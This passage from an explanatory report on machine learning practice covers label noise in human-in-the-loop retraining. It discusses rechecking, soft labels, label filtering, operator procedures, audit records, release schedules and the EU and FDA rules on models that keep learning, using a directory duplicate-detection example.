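Rechecking found more relevant papers than majority voting, with fewer readings. This is probably because a majority of three reviewers who each accept a relevant paper 70% of the time would accept it 78% of the time, whereas a second reading of every rejected paper would raise acceptance to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%. The model is used to pick which rejected papers to reread. Between 2% and 15% of the papers accepted with rechecking were irrelevant, compared with none under majority voting.

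The 91% depends on the simulation's assumption that each second look has an independent 70% chance of success. A reviewer who rejected a paper because they read the criteria narrowly will probably reject it again. The method works without multiple reviewers or a clean set of labels, but the model must be accurate enough to flag the labels that are actually wrong.

### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

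After all this, some labels will still be doubtful. A company can train on them without pretending to be certain by using soft labels, which give each class a probability. If $t_k$ is the probability for class k in the label and $f_k(x)$ the probability that the model gives it, the usual loss becomes

$$-\sum_k t_k \log f_k(x)$$

An ordinary label is the special case where one $t_k$ is 1 and the rest are 0. The probabilities can be set to the operators' vote shares or computed with the Dawid–Skene formula, and the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose ten operators label a pair and six enter "duplicate". The vote share is 0.60. But if each operator errs independently 15% of the time, the Dawid–Skene formula gives a probability of 0.97, because six correct answers and four mistakes are much more likely than four correct answers and six mistakes.

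The vote share is the better label if careful people can legitimately differ, and the Dawid–Skene estimate is better if a rule makes one answer right. The company has to decide which applies, because it can't be determined from the labels alone. Vote shares also need many labels per case, since three labels allow only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Khetan and colleagues use probabilities of the Dawid–Skene kind, and with the right matrix these can correct lopsided errors. For the cautious operators, a "different" becomes a 21% chance of a duplicate and a "duplicate" becomes a 94% chance. Their raw labels moved the model's cut-off to 0.64. With these soft labels, the average label for a pair with p = 0.50 is

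$$0.40 \times 0.94 + 0.60 \times 0.21 \approx 0.50$$

so the cut-off returns to 0.50. (This works out exactly because duplicates make up half of the pairs.) The matrix has to come from reliable labels, and one estimated from colleagues who are just as cautious would leave the cut-off where it was.

Soft labels also reduce the influence of unreliable operators. If an operator mislabels 15% of the examples in each class, the soft label gives 0.85 to the chosen class and 0.15 to the other, a difference of 0.70. For an operator who mislabels 40%, the difference is 0.20. Giving the second operator's labels less weight affects the model's decision boundary similarly, but neither approach removes that operator's consistent mistakes.

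Khetan and colleagues contrast their weights with an older correction that exactly cancels the average effect of label noise. The older correction multiplies the loss for the chosen class by 1.21 if 15% of an operator's labels are wrong, but by 25.5 if 49% are wrong, so a few labels from a very unreliable operator can dominate training.

### Leaving suspicious labels out

The most drastic option is to train without the doubtful labels. Neural networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so one common approach is to treat a label as suspect if the network fits it badly early in training. The company can then drop the case or keep it as unlabelled data.

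According to *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, such methods often fail when there are only a few labels per class. One of them classed most of the labels as wrong. The paper's method therefore uses a network that has already learned general visual features from unlabelled images. The method trains linear models on these features, using different parts of the labelled data, and drops a label if fewer than half of the models agree with it.

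The next step is to replace the rejected labels. The paper's selection method normally avoids images similar to ones already labelled. When the filter rejects a label, the method treats that region of the data as unlabelled and requests a label for a similar image. In simulations, this improved the choice of images even when the filter was perfect, so the benefit doesn't come only from better filtering.

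People repeatedly mislabel images from some regions because those images are hard for them to classify. A second version of the method therefore gives those regions lower priority, and lower still when the estimated share of wrong labels is high. On a set of 100 image classes where people had mislabeled 40% of the images, this version generally did slightly better than both the first version and ordinary selection.

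This approach needs no operator identities, repeated labels or clean set, but it needs good features and many similar cases. It also assumes that wrong labels are outliers, so it will probably miss many that repeat the model's own errors, as the methods tested by Adam and colleagues did. If all the operators misread the rule on renamed restaurants, they will give each replacement pair the same wrong label, and the filter will remove any correct label among them as an outlier.

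## Organising the operators' work and the release of new models

The methods for choosing training labels work badly when all the operators make the same mistake. To prevent or undo such mistakes, a company has to change how operators work and how it releases new models. These changes take working time, and there is less evidence for most of them than for the problems they address.

### Settling the case and labelling it

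The class an operator enters for a routed case determines both what the company does about the item now and what the next model learns from it. The best class can differ between these two purposes. Suppose the owner of the business directory thinks that merging two different restaurants is worse than listing one restaurant twice, and tells operators to enter "different" whenever they are in doubt. This rule is sensible for the directory, but it produces the kind of lopsided labels that moved the model's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.64 in the earlier example.

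UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, separates correcting predictions from labelling training data in Communications Mining, a product that classifies incoming messages. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, an operator sees the message with its predicted labels and confirms or corrects them. The automated process continues immediately with the operator's labels, but these are not used to retrain the model. The software marks the message as an exception, and a model trainer later reviews it and enters labels that may go into a future training set. UiPath says this keeps the training data consistent and protects it from incomplete or biased labels. For example, an operator who needs only one label to process an order might ignore others that also apply.

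Another UiPath product, AI Center, combines the two decisions. UiPath's *Using Data Labeling with human in the loop* describes a workflow in which a person also checks the low-confidence predictions, but the company then uploads the results as training data and starts a new training run without a trainer reviewing the labels. The stated aim is to improve the model's confidence in later predictions, but confidence is a poor measure of success because it can also rise when operators all make the same mistake.

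UiPath gives no measurements for either design, but the earlier rule of thumb for random errors allows a rough comparison. The company's 2,000 operator labels, 15% of them wrong, are about as useful as 980 perfect ones. A trainer who errs 5% of the time would have to label about 1,210 cases to match that, so separation takes a lot of labelling to deal with scattered errors. It is more useful against systematic errors, such as those caused by the directory owner's rule. It also helps with anchoring if the trainers don't see the prediction or the operator's answer.

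If operators judge each case before they see the prediction, a trainer can check a random sample of their labels and accept or reject whole groups, instead of relabelling everything. Either way, the trainers' own misreadings will affect the entire training set. Trainers who look only at exceptions never see the classifier's confident errors.

### Written definitions

Written class definitions help operators interpret the same word in the same way. A definition such as "two listings are duplicates if they describe the same business" does not cover the cases that reach the queue, so it needs borderline examples, each with the right answer and the reason for it. These could include a restaurant that has changed its name but kept its address and owner, or two branches that share a phone number.

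The evidence for this is mixed. The Setswana students had written guidelines and still often disagreed about negative and neutral tweets. The practitioners studied by Shankar and colleagues changed their criteria while grading, which suggests that nobody can write a complete definition in advance. The company therefore has to keep adding examples, and each addition can make older labels outdated. One person should decide on changes and number every version.

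The US Food and Drug Administration asks for something similar in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its advice to manufacturers on planning updates to medical devices that use AI. If clinicians supply the reference labels, the agency asks how many there were, what their qualifications were, what information they saw, how the manufacturer combined their answers, and what happens to cases with an equivocal or missing answer.

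### What the screen asks for

A "cannot tell" button lets operators abstain instead of guessing. Earlier theoretical work showed that guessing harms a learner much more than abstaining does. Suppose the operators have no idea about 200 of the 2,000 routed cases. If they have to guess, they get about 100 of these wrong, which is a third of their 300 errors. If they can abstain, the company gets 1,800 labels, about 200 of them wrong. By the same rule of thumb, these are as useful as about 1,090 perfect labels, compared with 980 for the full 2,000.

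The drawback is that someone else has to settle the 200 cases, or the company has to apply a default answer. Operators may also press the button to avoid work. If the company assigns cases at random, it can check for this by comparing how often each operator uses the button. It should also offer separate options for "the listings don't contain enough information" and "the definition doesn't cover this", because more information would solve the first problem and a new example would solve the second.

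A reason for each correction helps a trainer tell a slip from a misreading. If an operator enters "different" and selects "name has changed", the trainer can see which rule the operator applied. But if operators have to give reasons only when they disagree with the classifier, they may agree more often to save work, as people in the emissions task seem to have done. A company can avoid this by asking operators to choose a reason from a short list whatever they enter, or by asking for reasons only in a random tenth of cases.

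### Workload and comparison sessions

Limits on continuous work are meant to reduce slips, but they cost money because the company needs more staff for the same queue. The evidence doesn't support a particular limit. The Setswana students' agreement fell as their project went on, but their university work may have caused much of the decline. A company can look for its own limit by returning 40 old cases a week to the operators who first labelled them, some early in a shift and some late. This would take well under an hour. If operators contradict themselves more often late in the shift, the shifts are probably too long.

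Regular comparison sessions address differences in labelling that operators don't know they have. Everyone first labels the same 20 or so cases alone. The group then discusses the cases they labelled differently. The person responsible for the definitions decides the answer and adds the most useful cases to the examples. Labelling comes first because operators who talk beforehand will appear to agree more than they would have on their own.

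The evidence for these sessions is indirect. Agreement tended to fall among the cybersecurity analysts, who did not consult one another. Meta's reviewers improved after audits, but Meta also changed its guidelines and training. A confident colleague can also persuade the others in a session to adopt a wrong reading, so that they all make the same error. The 20 cases should therefore include some whose answers experts have already established.

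### Giving feedback and trusting the model

Correcting a model can change what people think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 crowd workers a system that supposedly detected faces in photographs. The researchers had themselves drawn the boxes around the faces and planted errors in 18 of the 90 images.

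One group removed wrong boxes and drew missing ones. They were told the system would learn from their corrections after every 30 images, and a 45-second pause made the updates seem real. The other group only marked each result right or wrong and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

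Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who gave a system corrections trusted it less and estimated its accuracy to be lower than those who didn't, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections. The effects were statistically significant but small, explaining roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 4% in estimated accuracy. Participants noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, but this had no significant effect on their trust.

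The researchers suggest that correcting an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable, whereas agreeing is quick. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of telling participants that the system was learning. It lasted about 14 minutes and required feedback on every image, so people who use a system for months or choose when to correct it may react differently.

Review queues could make the effect stronger, because operators see mostly the classifier's weakest predictions. In the running example, 92% of all predictions are right, but only 70% of those sent to operators are. An operator who distrusts the classifier may approve fewer wrong predictions, which would help, or may change more correct ones. Honeycutt and colleagues did not measure which happens. They propose telling users when they have spent a disproportionate amount of time on a system's weaknesses. A company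 could show operators both accuracy figures and explain that the lower one applies to the cases they review. This would take almost no effort, though nobody has shown that it improves labels.

### Records that make labels reversible

If the company discovers in June that operators misread a rule in March, it needs to find the affected labels. For every label, it should record:

- the operator and the time,
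- the version of the definitions,
- the version of the model, its prediction and its confidence score,
- whether the operator saw the prediction before answering,
- the operator's first answer, final answer and reason,
- any later decision by a trainer.

Software can store most of this automatically, so the main effort is in setting it up and protecting the operators' privacy. The earlier methods that estimate how each operator errs also require these records. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will trace data problems and when they will remove obsolete data.

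The same records make it possible to undo a bad release. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning devices to a previous version. In a retraining loop, restoring the old model is not enough, because the faulty model has already influenced new labels. If the company leaves those labels in the training set, the next model may learn the same fault.

Suppose a faulty model was in use for two weeks. It produced 16,000 pseudo-labels, and operators labelled the 4,000 cases it routed to them. The company should delete the pseudo-labels and let the restored model score those items again. It can keep the labels that operators entered before seeing the model's prediction. It needs to recheck confirmations that operators entered with the prediction on screen, because some may repeat the model's mistakes. If the company overwrote the operators' first answers or didn't record the model version,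 it can't tell these groups apart and would have to discard or recheck all 4,000 operator labels.

### Scheduled releases and continuous updating

A company that collects labels every day could also update its model every day. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, compares three approaches:

| | Monitoring | Collection of new data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Occasional | When needed | Infrequent |
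| Dynamic | Continuous | When needed | Regular, as separate releases |
| Continuous | Continuous | Ongoing | Regular, in an ongoing loop |

Continuous updating responds fastest to changing conditions, but it leaves little time for a trainer to review labels or to test the new model. Adam and colleagues also found that frequent updates made the decline in performance worse when models were trained only on recent data. A team can collect data continuously but release models on a schedule, for example every four weeks, and make an exception if monitoring shows a sudden drop in performance.

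Scheduled releases also help the people who work with the model. Hatherley points out that users learn when to rely on a system, and that an update can make this knowledge outdated. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint accuracy of people and a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered as people adjusted. An operator who has learned that the classifier handles renamed restaurants badly but branches well may keep checking the wrong cases after an update reverses this pattern.

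One of Hatherley's suggestions is an update card, a short notice describing changes in performance, training data and known limitations. Such cards are impractical if the model changes every other day. They also give users more to read and, because they describe the model in general, can't explain why its answer in a particular case has changed. A few examples of predictions that have changed would probably be more useful to operators than a new overall accuracy figure.

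A person should approve each release, because an automatic gate can miss small declines. An approver can examine the predictions that changed, and may know that last month's definitions altered the meaning of a class. However, approvers can be anchored too, and seeing that a model has passed can sway them to agree, so they should look at a sample of changed predictions before they see the gate's result. This takes a few hours per release, and the recommendation is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

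### Legal requirements

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or at least minimise, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The high-risk category includes many uses in areas such as hiring, but a directory's duplicate detector would probably not qualify. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants and becomes more so when a company retrains it on its own output.

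These obligations do not yet apply in December 2026, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

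Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit on feedback and does not make clear whether a model that a company retrains and approves once a month "continues to learn". The same paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people. A company covered by the Act would therefore be unwise to assume that scheduled releases exempt it.

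In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. It can obtain this in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022. The FDA's guidance on what a plan should contain is not binding.

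One example in the 2024 edition is a patient monitor whose manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms by retraining. If the new model raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the agreed margin, the manufacturer can release it. If retraining also lets the monitor predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, it needs a new authorisation.

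Several of the FDA's recommendations would suit any retraining loop. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state what triggers retraining and keep test data away from developers. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one, which helps to catch a slow decline over many updates. If a manufacturer can't resolve the reason a model failed its tests, it should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but notes that such updates add complexity and suggests limiting what they can change.

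It also asks whether errors in the reference labels are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them, as may well happen if clinicians saw the device's output before labelling.

The current final version is the FDA's August 2025 edition, with the same title. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made AI guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, so further changes are possible. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of regulators has also published guidance on such plans for software, intended to harmonise national rules.

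### One week under the full procedure

Suppose the directory company adopts all of these measures. Its operators judge each routed case before seeing the prediction, and can enter "cannot tell". Of the 2,000 routed cases, trainers label the 200 marked "cannot tell" and recheck a random 300 of the other 1,800 without seeing the earlier answers. Two auditors independently label a random sample of 200 accepted cases. The company releases a model every four weeks, after labelling the roughly 400 items on which the old and new models disagree. The times are invented.

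| Task | Time | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Operators settle 2,000 routed cases | 1 minute each | 33 |
| Trainers label 200 "cannot tell" cases | 3 minutes each | 10 |
| Trainers recheck 300 operator labels | 2 minutes each | 10 |
| Two auditors label 200 accepted cases | 1 minute each per auditor | 7 |
| Five people attend a comparison session | 1 hour each | 5 |
| One person maintains definitions and records | – | 2 |
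| Release checks and approval | 8 hours every four weeks | 2 |
| **Total** | | **69** |

The operators' own work takes 33 hours, so the full procedure roughly doubles the time. The increase is larger compared with a company that shows its operators predictions from the start. If seeing the predictions saved them as much time as it saved the staff searching clinical notes, they would need only about 19 hours.

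To see what the extra 36 hours achieve, we assume that trainers and auditors make no mistakes and that trainers can settle half of the "cannot tell" cases. The company leaves the other half out of training and adds half of the audited cases to its frozen test set.

| Source of training labels | Labels | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, after the trainers' recheck | 1,800 | 167 |
| Trainers, from "cannot tell" cases | 100 | 0 |
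| Audited accepted cases | 100 | 0 |
| Pseudo-labels | 7,800 | 195 |
| Total | 9,800 | 362 |

The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 3.7%, a modest gain for twice the work. At a minute per label, majority voting would take about 42 extra hours and remove about 180 wrong labels, compared with 138 here, so the two methods are about equally efficient against scattered errors.

The procedure is more valuable in a week when the operators all misread a rule in the same way. Suppose the company changes its rule on renamed restaurants, and the operators all misunderstand it and label 100 cases wrongly. Majority voting would confirm all 100 labels. The trainers' random sample would contain about 17 of these cases, all concerning the same kind of pair and wrong in the same direction. The trainers could then use the recorded reasons and definition version to find the rest, relabel all 100 in a little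 over three hours, and add an example to the definition before the next release.

A company that can't carry out the whole procedure could begin with the audit, which takes seven hours a week and is the only part that regularly checks accepted cases. If its operators' errors are mostly scattered, it may not need the trainers' recheck every week, but it should still do one after every change to the definitions, preferably with a trainer who helped to write the new rule. If the trainers misread the rule in the same way as the operators, their labels will match, and the company may not discover the mistake until customers complain.
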